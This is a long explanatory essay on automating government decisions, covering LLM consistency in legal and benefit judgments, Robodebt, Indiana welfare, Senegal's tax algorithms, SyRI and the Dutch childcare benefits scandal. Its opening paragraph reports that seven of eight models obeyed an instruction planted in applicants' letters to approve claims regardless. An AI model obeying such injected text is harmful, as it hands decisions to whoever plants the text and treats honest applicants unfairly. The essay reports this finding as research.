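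An ordinary program could also check whether 672 is less than 680, and it would give the same answer every time. Applying a rule that needs judgement is a harder test for a language model. When Chun and Elkins changed the facts so that the decision should change too, the models responded correctly at least 97 per cent of the time in the loan and medical cases. In two student appeals, where the models had to judge whether the paperwork was good enough, they responded correctly only about half the time. Seven of the eight models also obeyed a planted instruction to approve regardless, so an agency would have to stop applicants from putting such instructions in their letters.

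The order of the arguments may also matter. *Jagged Judges* reports that Claude 4.6 Opus changed 2 per cent of its verdicts when the two opposing arguments swapped places. Some of those changes may be random variation that also occurs when nothing is altered. But if order itself affects decisions on benefit claims, a claimant could occasionally lose because the form puts the agency's side first.

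Pokharel and colleagues also used two small language models to rank the St. Louis households by repeatedly choosing which of two households should have priority. When they ran each model twice, its two rankings correlated at between 0.03 and 0.48. The researchers could not send confidential files to an outside company, so they used models far weaker than today's best. Each run used a random 40 per cent of the possible pairs, which may have lowered the correlations somewhat, but even in the smallest group each household was compared with about 130 others.

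In a separate test on ten published pairs of households, larger models, including GPT-4, usually made the same choice when given the same pair again. Across pairs, though, they switched between favouring the household in greater need and the one more likely to stay housed, so an applicant could not have predicted their decisions from any single principle.

### Consistently wrong answers

Models that agree may share an error. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared how people and models answered 25 questions about what is reasonable. People's answers varied widely, while the models' answers clustered tightly, often within the human range. But on a question about immigrant detention, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94 per cent of comparisons. Such questions have no agreed right answer, so the gap doesn't prove that the models were wrong. If courts relied on these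 models, though, every detainee would face the same leaning, and asking for a different model would hardly help.

On questions of legal interpretation discussed in *Generative Gap Filling*, three models' answers differed from the average human answer by 20 to 24 percentage points, about as much as a typical person's did (21 to 23 points). Averaging the answers of a hundred people brings us close to the group's view, but averaging a hundred runs of one model mostly reproduces that model's error.

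Repeating a test can make a wrong answer look reliable. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 30 contract questions twelve times each. Its answers to 25 of them never changed, and four of those 25 answers were wrong.

### Similar cases in Chinese courts

China has made consistency an official aim of its courts. According to China Justice Observer's *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (2019), the Supreme People's Court hopes to use AI to make judgments consistent with earlier ones, partly to supervise trials effectively. Since 2020 the court has required judges to search for earlier cases with similar facts and legal issues and to consider following them.

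*When Algorithms Meet Justice* (University of Cologne, 2026) describes how a prosecutor in Shanghai enters the details of a case into the "206" system, which recommends similar cases. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China AI Justice Atlas* reports that some Chinese systems also propose a sentencing range. A defendant's lawyer with the same tools could estimate the sentence in advance, which would make the outcome more predictable. But a judge who departs from the range may have to explain the decision to superiors, and that could discourage justified exceptions as well as careless ones.

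The courts' published results mostly concern speed. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng) reports that, by the court's own count, judges in Shenzhen used AI to handle 50 per cent more cases in 2025 than in 2024. Faster judgments could be more or less consistent. *Rethinking China's emerging case law system* (Xu, 2025) examines more than 10,000 judgments from 2019 to 2021 and disputes the common view that the Supreme People's Court's "guiding cases" are binding in practice. The study is valuable evidence of how judges use earlier cases, but it does not establish that software made their sentences more consistent.

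Shenzhen's system is now going to courts in dozens more cities, so researchers could test whether it makes sentences more predictable. They could measure how much sentences for similar offences vary between judges in the same court, and compare the change in courts that get the system early with the change in those that get it late. Even a clear fall in variation would not rule out bias. If the recommended cases are too harsh, judges who follow them will add more harsh cases to the collection the software uses for its next recommendations.

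### Why consistent decisions can still be a surprise

People need to know the criteria to foresee a decision, but agencies sometimes have good reasons to hide them. If a tax office published exactly how large a deduction triggers an inspection, cheats would stay just below the limit. Secrecy does more harm in a benefits office, where honest applicants need to know which documents to bring. Sometimes the agency doesn't know the criteria either. The Chicago police never obtained the model that scored the people on their list, so they could not have fully explained the scores to those people.

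Published criteria are of little use to people who don't know what data the agency holds about them. A man who had the formula for the first Chicago list still could not have worked out his score without knowing what had happened to everyone the police had ever arrested with him.

Rules can also change before people hear about the change. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems could put new regulations into effect almost instantly. A traditional ministry needs months to print guidance and train staff, which gives newspapers, charities and lawyers time to find out what is coming. Legislators could restore some of this delay by requiring a notice period for every change to the software. But a notice period would not solve another problem that Kulveit and colleagues fear, which is that rules written by and for machines might become too complex for citizens to follow without AI.

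One proposal is to let a language model read the file but not make the decision. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes a model that extracts facts for a benefit claim and passes them to a separate network whose nodes each represent a condition, such as employment status or contribution record. Applicants who disagree can then point to the condition the system got wrong. If the agency published the network, they could also check the conditions before applying. But the proposal has so far been illustrated only with a hypothetical file, and the language model might still read the same payslip differently on different days.

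Human decisions can be more predictable than the variation between officials suggests. *The Judge Variable* (2025) recounts an experiment in which a model predicted court decisions from the judges' surnames alone, and its developers concluded that the judges strongly influenced the outcome. An experienced lawyer makes similar predictions from memory, which helps clients who can afford such a lawyer and already know who will hear their case. A published formula would make decisions much more predictable for everyone else, but with an unpublished model, even clients with experienced lawyers would have to guess.

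None of these consistency tests directly measures how well people can predict the decisions that affect them. To measure that, researchers would have to ask applicants to predict the outcomes of their applications, then compare how often they were right when officials decided and when software did.

### The case for rules and the case for exceptions

*Refugee Roulette* quotes Robert Jackson, who told Congress in 1940 that it offends our sense of justice when a judgment depends on "a purely fortuitous circumstance; namely the personality of the particular judge". His complaint reflects the ideal of the rule of law, under which known rules bind officials as well as citizens. People can plan their lives when they can foresee how the state will apply its rules. A family can sign a lease, for example, if it knows its housing benefit will continue. Known rules also limit favouritism, because a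 refused applicant can show that her neighbour got a permit on the same facts.

But people write rules with ordinary cases in mind. A rule that refuses a residence permit to anyone without a birth certificate may work well for most applicants but fail someone from a town whose records burned in a war. An official with discretion could accept a school register instead. Discretion can also direct help to people who benefit more from it. Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier research in which caseworkers sometimes gave intensive housing support to less vulnerable households, and these households gained more from it.

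Experiments with judges show how hard it is to tell good discretion from bad. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal adapted from an experiment with professional judges. The judges were influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas GPT-4o followed precedent regardless. The researchers could not prompt it to behave more like the judges. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that in a later experiment on which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute, AI models made no mistakes, while judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong.

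Posner suspects that the models' strictness may be a weakness, since law students also apply rules rigidly and few people would want them as judges. Whether it is a weakness depends on why judges are lenient. Many legal systems would regard leniency toward a remorseful defendant as mercy, but a defendant who is treated leniently for his good looks has only been lucky. The models can also be swayed by such influences. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that prestige swayed them less than it sways people, but that they had a stronger tendency than people to see victims as virtuous.

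Whether letting officials make exceptions is worth the added inconsistency depends on how common unusual cases are. Suppose an office handles 1,000 claims, of which 30 are unusual. A fixed rule decides all the ordinary claims correctly and all the unusual ones wrongly, so it makes 30 mistakes. Officials with full discretion decide the unusual claims correctly but misjudge 10 per cent of the ordinary ones, so they make 97 mistakes. The rule is more accurate overall, but all its mistakes affect people with unusual claims.

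The office could do better than either by letting software decide ordinary claims and sending unusual ones to officials. This works only if somebody notices which claims are unusual, and the form often has no place for the detail that makes them so. Applicants can supply that detail themselves if the office tells them the rule in time and gives them a way to reach someone allowed to make an exception.

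## Does automation deliver cheaper services, more tax revenue and less corruption?

A government can use a program to decide one more case for almost nothing, while it has to pay a salary to an official who considers exceptions. It saves money this way only if the program does the work about as well as the official did and nobody has to pay for its mistakes later. Similarly, a demand for payment is worth nothing as revenue if the person doesn't owe the money. Claims that automation reduces corruption are harder to check because people hide the bribes they take.

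### Minutes saved and cases finished

In late 2024 the UK's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that drafts text and summarises documents and meetings. Users estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 per cent of a working day, according to the service's 2025 report on the three-month trial. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own evaluation of the assistant, which included watching some staff do set tasks. Staff with the assistant summarised reports faster and better than staff without it, but they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

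Today's assistants are much stronger, so the spreadsheet result is probably out of date. It is still difficult to turn saved time into lower spending. On the trial's figures, 17 users together save a full working day every day, but the department can't cut a post unless it reorganises the work so that 16 people can do it. Otherwise the time may go into better work or into things of little value, such as longer emails, and taxpayers pay the same salaries plus the software licence.

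Output is easier to measure where the work consists of separate cases. In Peru's environmental enforcement, managers used to assign cases to analysts. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) tested automated assignment and found that it reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and the automated system did not preserve that pattern. Adding a suggested completion date to a case, a much simpler change, raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points. A program with good data on analysts' experience might match the managers' results, but its designers would first need to know how the managers were assigning cases.

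An algorithm had better results in child protection in Northampton County, in the United States. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a randomized test with 4,752 referrals over 14 months, in which supervisors received the algorithm's risk score alongside the usual records. With the score, supervisors placed more of the children at highest predicted risk in foster care and arranged more services for them, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened. Because supervisors still made the decisions, the county still paid their salaries, and it presumably spent more on foster care.

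### Indiana's welfare offices

Indiana also tried to save on salaries. In 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract worth more than a billion dollars with a group of companies led by IBM to process applications for food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Until then, families had dealt with a caseworker in their county office. Under the new system they applied online or through a call centre, sent their documents to a central office, and spoke to whoever answered the phone. If a document was lost or someone missed a scheduled call, the office could record a "failure to cooperate" and end the benefit.

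The system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties in stages before the governor cancelled the contract in 2009. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023), the economists Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer used this staged rollout to compare counties that already had the system with counties that did not. A year after automation, enrolment was 15 per cent lower for food stamps, 24 per cent lower for cash assistance and 4 per cent lower for Medicaid.

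Lower enrolment cuts spending, but this is a genuine saving only if the people who dropped out did not qualify. Wu and Meyer found that among people already on benefits, the needier ones were more likely to lose them. Medicaid enrolment also stayed low for some time after the state scrapped the system. The state and IBM then spent most of a decade suing each other over the failure.

Indiana's system was crude by today's standards. A current language model could read a badly scanned payslip or phone an applicant to ask for a missing page. Whether it would depends on what the government asks and pays for. The Emirati plan for AI agents, for example, includes a target for faster government operations, which an agency can meet by instantly rejecting every incomplete application. To find out whether the service had improved, the government would also have to count how many eligible people got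 what they applied for.

Schneier on Security describes an American programme that rewards companies for using AI to refuse requests for Medicare treatment that seems wasteful. Critics call it a bounty on denying care. The same technology could just as well speed up approvals if the government paid for that instead.

### Valuing houses in Dakar

The best evidence that software can raise revenue comes from Dakar, Senegal. Property owners there owe a yearly tax of 8.6 per cent of the rent their property earns or could earn, with a discount for people who live in their own homes. Most rentals are informal, so the tax office has little data on rents. Officials used to estimate a property's value by visiting it and talking to the occupants.

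Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, tested an alternative during the city's first digital property census. They randomly split 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, in half. In one half, officials set the values themselves. In the other, an algorithm calculated them from satellite images and from features that officials recorded on a tablet. The researchers also applied a version of the algorithm that used only a property's location and built area, with no input from officials. They compared all three methods with certified assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties.

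| Method of valuation | Reduction in the gap from market value | Effective tax rate, most valuable fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' judgement | (baseline) | 1.7% |
| Algorithm with officials' observations | 45% | 5.2% |
| Algorithm without officials | 56% | 6.6% |

Officials generally undervalued properties, especially expensive ones. Under their valuations, the cheapest fifth of properties faced an effective tax rate of 3.8 per cent, more than twice the rate for the most valuable fifth. Differences between individual officials explained 34 per cent of the variation in undervaluation, so a property's tax bill also depended partly on who valued it.

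Knebelmann and colleagues found little sign that corruption explained officials' low valuations of expensive houses. Officials who valued houses from photographs, with nothing to gain from a low figure, undervalued the expensive ones just as they did in the field. They also valued the same house 31 per cent lower if they read that its owner was retired. The officials lacked knowledge of the market, whereas the algorithm was trained on 4,916 professional valuations.

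Without the officials' input, the algorithm raised the total amount assessed by 68 per cent. The tax paid per franc spent on assessment rose from 8.5 to 35 francs. But the government still has to collect the larger bills, and only about 9 per cent of owners in these neighbourhoods had been paying the tax. The algorithm was also more likely than officials to overvalue cheap properties. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that the government could avoid this by leaving the cheapest fifth to officials and using the algorithm for the rest.

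### Choosing whom to audit

Senegal got the opposite result when an algorithm chose which firms to audit. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (*Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, 2025) persuaded the tax administration to let inspectors select half of the annual audit programme and to select the other half using a transparent risk score. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm chose. Those audits detected 47 per cent less evasion, cost more relative to the evasion they detected, and did not reduce corruption. The size of the shortfall in detected evasion is much less certain than its direction, because an earlier version of the paper put it at 89 per cent.

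The two Senegalese studies share an author, Bassirou Sarr, and their findings are compatible. A surveyor can look at a house and value it, so the property algorithm had thousands of good valuations to learn from. Nobody had a comparable list of how much tax each firm evaded, so, as Knebelmann and colleagues explain, the audit score resembled a checklist of international best practice. It was also compared with highly skilled inspectors, while the officials who valued houses knew little about house prices. But Bachas and colleagues estimate that even machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

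Italy has far better records. In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used data on about 19 million tax returns from small businesses and 257,701 audits to train a model to predict how much evasion an audit would uncover. They estimated that replacing the tax agency's least promising 10 per cent of audits with audits selected using the model would raise detected evasion by as much as 39 per cent and the amount recovered by 29 per cent.

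As with bail, nobody knows what an audit that never took place would have found. Battaglini and colleagues got round this by drawing the replacements from returns that the agency passed over one year but audited later. Suppose that 100 audits detect €100,000 in total. Dropping the ten weakest would lose only about €3,100, so their replacements would have to detect about €42,000 to bring the total to €139,000. That is more than four times as much as ten average audits detect.

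That may be too optimistic, because the model has never chosen a real audit and the agency's staff had already picked out the returns that the agency later audited. Battaglini and colleagues therefore made a more cautious estimate, which assumes that the replacements are only average. Detected evasion then rises by 6.5 per cent and recovered evasion by 7.4 per cent. Even these gains assume that inspectors would carry out the audits the computer chose, and inspectors in Senegal often did not.

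The amount of money an audit programme raises also depends on what it looks for. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the US Internal Revenue Service audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The agency does not record race and did not use it to select returns, so the researchers had to estimate the disparity statistically. They used more than 148 million returns and about 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year (Stanford HAI, 2023).

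Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. In auditing them, the agency prioritized excessive credit claims over other kinds of underpayment. Elzayn and colleagues simulated an algorithm that audited the same number of these claimants but looked for the largest total underpayment. It selected fewer Black taxpayers and detected more unpaid tax, but more of its audits concerned business income, and each audit cost more. An agency that prefers cheap audits may therefore collect less money and audit more Black taxpayers.

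### How Robodebt created debts that nobody owed

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to make administration cheaper and bring in money. It checked for welfare overpayments as far back as 2010. The tax office had figures for people's annual earnings, but the correct benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight. Robodebt therefore used income averaging, which spreads a year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights.

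In a simplified example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. She reports everything correctly and owes nothing. But her yearly income is A$26,000, so after averaging she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was on benefit. If the rules let her earn A$150 a fortnight and cut her benefit by 50 cents for each dollar above that, she now seems to have been overpaid:

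false debt = 13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$5,525

Averaging can also hide a real debt. Under the same rules, someone who is on benefit all year and earns A$300 every second fortnight should lose A$75 of benefit in each fortnight with earnings. Her average is A$150 a fortnight, the most she can earn without losing any benefit, so she seems to owe nothing. The department was looking for overpayments, so only the errors that created debts led to letters.

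Before Robodebt, welfare officials also matched tax data, but they generally treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, the department saved the cost of checking each case by expecting recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. If recipients didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the department could rely on their averaged income.

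A better algorithm would not have fixed the scheme, because no model can reliably work out from the yearly total which fortnights a person worked. The department needed fortnightly records, or an official who would ask the employer for them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, concluded that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and broke Australia's social security law. The government began a pilot in 2015 and faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but it kept raising debts solely from averages until November 2019. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted the Commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

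The Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, also blamed the people involved. She found it remarkable how little interest anyone had taken in whether the scheme was legal, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary from Australia's banking regulator. She criticised how far public servants went to please ministers who wanted savings.

### What the scheme cost

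The Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people under Robodebt, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. The scheme saved A$406 million, less than a tenth of the A$4.7 billion the government had expected. The Royal Commission put the cost of running and winding up the scheme at A$971 million, leaving a net loss of about A$565 million, as minister Bill Shorten read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

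In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administering the payments, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. Of this, A$1.76 billion is debt the government forgave, according to The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal*. The government had no right to most of that money, so the A$2.4 billion overstates what taxpayers lost and shouldn't be added to the Commission's A$971 million.

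Some recipients went without food and some died by suicide, according to AAP. As in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, people with little money had to fight accusations the state should have checked before making. Those who want their compensation assessed individually can expect the first payments in mid-2028, thirteen years after the pilot began, because a person now has to review each case.

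### Corruption without a bribe

Two officials behind Robodebt engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. In 2015, Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department while it helped to prepare the proposal for the Cabinet. In 2017, Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. The commission cleared four other people and decided it lacked enough admissible evidence for a prosecution. The misconduct was deceit in getting the system approved and keeping it running, and neither official altered a calculation or took money from a welfare recipient.

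This is a different problem from the low-level corruption that supporters of AI hope to end. Software can reduce that corruption by taking over decisions from clerks or helping auditors find officials who steal.

Brazil is a good place to test the second approach because its federal government chose which municipalities to audit by lottery. Researchers therefore have audit results from a random sample of municipalities, which avoids the problem Battaglini and colleagues faced. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni trained a model to predict corruption from municipal budgets. They estimated that using the model to choose where to audit would detect almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of random audits.

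This was a simulation, and mayors would change their behavior in response to a real system. A mayor who learned which budget lines raise the score could move the money to other lines. A mayor who knew his score was low might also steal more freely, because he would have less reason to fear an audit than under the lottery, where any mayor can be picked. The government could limit both problems by keeping some audits random, which would also supply new data for training the model.

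Computers have reduced theft in practice, though without AI. In *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (2020), Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied a large experiment in an Indian scheme that pays rural people to work on public projects. Local offices used to receive money in advance, but in the experiment they received it only after entering workers' details and wages in an electronic system. Spending fell by 24 per cent while employment rose slightly, and the personal wealth of the scheme's officials fell by 10 per cent. This is strong evidence that less money was stolen. However, payments also took longer.

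China built a more ambitious system, Zero Trust, to catch corrupt officials. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that it could search more than 150 government databases for possible signs of corruption, such as an unusual bank transfer or a relative's new car. According to the newspaper, the system had flagged 8,721 officials for misconduct since 2012, and most of them kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. The report relied largely on people involved in the project, and nobody has published a test of how accurate the system was or whether it reduced corruption.

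Zero Trust had reached only about 1 per cent of China's counties and cities, and some of those had already switched it off. Officials there resisted it, according to the same report. An anti-corruption system needs data and permission from the government it monitors, so corrupt officials may be able to block it.

### Albania since Diella's appointment

Diella has had the title of minister for more than a year, but there is still no evidence that it has made a tender less corrupt. In January 2026 it could not yet summarise bids to identify the best-qualified bidder, but would "soon" be able to, according to a New York Times report cited in Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*. Letting people get documents without paying a bribe is a real gain if it has lasted, but ordinary web forms can do this too.

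The bid-rigging case against the heads of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, involves eight people, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that prosecutors allege senior officials at the agency favoured a criminal group and took kickbacks. The allegations concern the agency's purchases, not Diella's code. But AKSHI runs the country's digital infrastructure, so anyone who controls it would be well placed to influence an automated tender.

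Prime Minister Edi Rama has stood by the plan. In a speech to AKSHI's staff, which the Albanian Council of Ministers published, he credited them with more than 1,000 online services and promised to work with Nvidia and Microsoft on AI for procurement. According to DW, the actor has sued the government over Diella's use of her face and voice and wants €1 million in damages.

Even if the software works correctly and nobody tampers with it, an official can rig a tender by choosing the scoring weights before the first bid arrives. For example, one firm might offer to build a road for €10 million and have 5 years' experience, while another asks €13 million and has 20 years'. A program gives the cheapest bid full marks for price and the most experienced firm full marks for experience, and scales the other marks in proportion. If price counts for 80 points and experience for 20, the cheaper firm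 wins by 85 points to about 82. If an official changes the weights to 60 and 40, the more expensive firm wins by about 86 to 70, and the public pays €3 million more.

The government may have good reasons to value experience, so the weights alone don't prove that anyone cheated. To corrupt a committee of evaluators, a briber may have to win over several members, any of whom might reveal the bribe. With an automated tender, he may need only the person who sets the weights or writes the requirements. Rival firms could at least challenge a biased formula if the government published it before bidding began and recorded every later change. An outside auditor would also need access to those records without asking the agency that keeps them.

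## How do citizens lose influence when officials are replaced by software?

People who design software for benefits, taxes and fines choose which questions it includes and what follows from each answer. This gives them the same kind of power as people who set the scoring weights for an automated tender. Most of the evidence comes from programs with fixed rules, some of them decades old, so citizens began to lose influence in this way well before modern AI.

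### How discretion moved from caseworkers to designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Netherlands automated student grants in stages. Officials originally judged each applicant's talent and need. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. In the mid-1960s, officials began using computers to store records and print decisions. By the early 1980s, they could do little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. A 1986 law then fixed the criteria in such detail that staff only had to type in the forms, and nobody considered an application individually unless the student filed an objection.

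Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let the driver off with a warning. If the driver refused to pay a fine, a prosecutor and then a judge would look at the circumstances, and the prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a computer sent a fixed fine. Drivers could still appeal to a prosecutor, but the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign. At first, the notice did not give the collection agency's telephone number.

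When software replaces officials, somebody still has to interpret the law. If the law lets students claim travel expenses, for example, somebody must decide which expenses count. The designers of one student grants system built in one reading of the travel rules, and a court later rejected that reading.

Software designers never meet the people their choices affect. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) studied Dutch child benefit and income tax, where computers decided 77 per cent of benefit applications and about 90 per cent of the 11 million yearly tax returns. Software also selected which of the remaining cases an official would see. The systems' managers saw interventions by individual citizens as disruptions and avoided them as far as possible.

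Zouridis and colleagues conclude from a Dutch parliamentary inquiry into failed computer projects that politicians still have little control over the specialists, even though designers formally answer to managers and ministers, who have to approve their changes. If ministers did have control, voters might gain influence, because one program might be easier to control than thousands of clerks.

### Policy that nobody debated

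American law gives people two main ways to influence a government agency. They can comment on a general rule before the agency adopts it, and they can ask for a hearing when the agency decides their own case. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) argues that automation weakens both. A programmer who mistranslates a rule into code has in effect made a new rule, which nobody outside the agency has seen or discussed.

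Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, which made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. One rule denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer if their income exceeded limits that were not in any law. Other incorrect rules favoured claimants, such as one that gave food stamps to students who did not work the required 20 hours a week. The Denver Post reported on the cancer patients in May 2005, but the state did not correct the income rule until March 2007.

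Programmers seldom change benefit rules on purpose. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), by Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, attributes the wrong rules in benefits systems mostly to mistakes and inattention. When a mistake cuts a benefit without even the minister knowing, voters can't respond to it as they could to a cut made openly, by punishing the minister.

Software can also influence policy before anyone writes the code. In Massachusetts, computer specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been hard and expensive to automate. In Florida, the online application for benefits in 2005 had no option for a relative, such as a grandmother, to apply on a child's behalf, although state law gave relatives that right. Staff could not help them because the online form was the only way to apply. The state agreed to add the option after lawyers sued.

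Dutch politicians approved the changes to student grants and traffic fines one by one, through new regulations and spending on computers. Bovens and Zouridis found that there was never an explicit debate about whether to replace officials' judgement.

### Appealing without knowing the reasons

Citron imagines a woman in Colorado who loses her flat, stays with her sister for two weeks and then sleeps on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which could entitle her to more food stamps, but the software doesn't classify her that way. The caseworker may have entered her stay with her sister incorrectly, or a programmer may have miscoded the definition of homelessness. If she doesn't know which, she can't prepare her appeal, because a letter from her sister would help only if the caseworker made the mistake.

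Colorado's system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision (an audit trail), so staff could not find the error for her either. Its designers could have included one but chose not to. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid benefits within six months.

Abiri distinguishes two kinds of opacity in AI systems. People may not know which facts led to a particular decision, or what general rules the system follows. Individuals need the facts to appeal, and voters need the rules to debate the policy. Old software can hide both. Zouridis and colleagues found that programmers had added to the Dutch child benefit and tax systems for so many years that even computer experts could not isolate the decision rules.

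Even a successful appeal may not undo all the damage. The Dutch tax office passes its figure for a person's income to other agencies, which use it to decide on means-tested benefits. In some systems nobody can delete a wrong entry, and staff can only add a note that it is inaccurate. A woman who gets her income corrected at the tax office may still have to argue with the agencies that received the old figure.

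### The judgment against SyRI

A Dutch court considered secret rules in a case about SyRI (System Risk Indication), which the government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. When agencies such as a city council and the tax office asked for an analysis, a national agency linked their files in encrypted form and searched them for signs of fraud. It decrypted only the results that indicated a higher risk. The social affairs ministry assessed these and informed the agencies, which could then investigate, but SyRI itself did not stop anyone's benefit.

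Civil rights groups challenged SyRI, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. But the government had not disclosed the risk model or the indicators it used, so neither the court nor the people whose files it searched could check them. The law also did not require the government to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. The court concluded that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. It also saw a risk of discrimination, because the government had used SyRI in poor neighbourhoods and nobody could verify whether it was biased.

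The SyRI ruling did not ban risk scoring in general, and a government could try again with a more open system. But the judges treated secrecy as a harm in itself, without requiring proof that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. This matters because people who don't know they have been flagged can hardly prove they were wrongly accused.

### Fewer people who can refuse

Officials sometimes resist the software they work with. While Colorado's programmers delayed fixing the system's errors, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around them. Zouridis and colleagues cite research showing that Dutch inspectors also kept some discretion after automation by behaving strategically. Such workarounds are possible only while staff enter the data, and staff can also abuse them.

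A government that wants to do something illegal has more to fear from its staff. Suppose that 200 caseworkers have to carry out an unlawful policy, and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

If software does the work and only five engineers know about the policy, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The first figure is probably too high, because people in an office are influenced by their managers and colleagues. An engineer who refuses may also disrupt the policy more than a caseworker would, since the government might not be able to run the system without her. Still, it is easier to find five willing people than 200, and a government's need for many willing people is part of the implicit influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

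### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a good test of these mechanisms because officials and software both took part. The government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and reclaims any excess later. In 2013 the tax authorities adopted a model to find applications that might contain errors or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model gave each application a risk score and could change its own workings as it learned from experience. Applicants without Dutch nationality got higher scores. Payments were suspended immediately after a high score, and an official then investigated the family without being able to see what had raised it.

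Officials asked the parents for more evidence but often refused to say what was missing. They could label a parent a fraudster for any error, however small. The authorities could take back the whole benefit because of a missing signature, or because parents paid their share of the bill late or incompletely. The authorities also had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to pursue weak cases.

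The rule that parents could lose their whole benefit for underpaying their own share hit poor families hardest. Suppose two families each have a childcare bill of €10,000. The poorer one gets the maximum benefit of 96 per cent, or €9,600, and has to pay €400 itself. The richer one gets 33.3 per cent, or €3,330. If each pays €50 less than its own share, the poorer family can owe the state €9,600 and the richer one €3,330. If parents with the fraud label had to repay more than €3,000, the state automatically treated them as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, so they could not pay in instalments.

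By June 2021, 42,000 parents and carers had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. Some families had lost their homes. Amnesty International does not attribute all of this harm to the model. But according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022), the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights studied applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the authorities selected parents of foreign descent for checks up to twice as often as parents of Dutch descent.

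### Who forced the government to stop?

The parents could do little on their own. In late 2016 a childminder agency in Eindhoven noticed that a tax official had a spreadsheet listing parents' second nationalities. Its complaint and another from a daycare centre in Almere led the Dutch data protection authority to investigate, according to NL Times' *Investigation launched into ethnic profiling at Dutch Tax Authority*. A childcare business dealt with many families, so it may have been better placed to notice a pattern than a single family, which could easily have believed that its own case was an isolated mistake.

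Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. The scandal became public in 2018, partly through journalists. In July 2020 the data protection authority found that the tax office had discriminated against parents with dual nationality. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the office should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014 but still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018. It finished deleting them only in mid-2020, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

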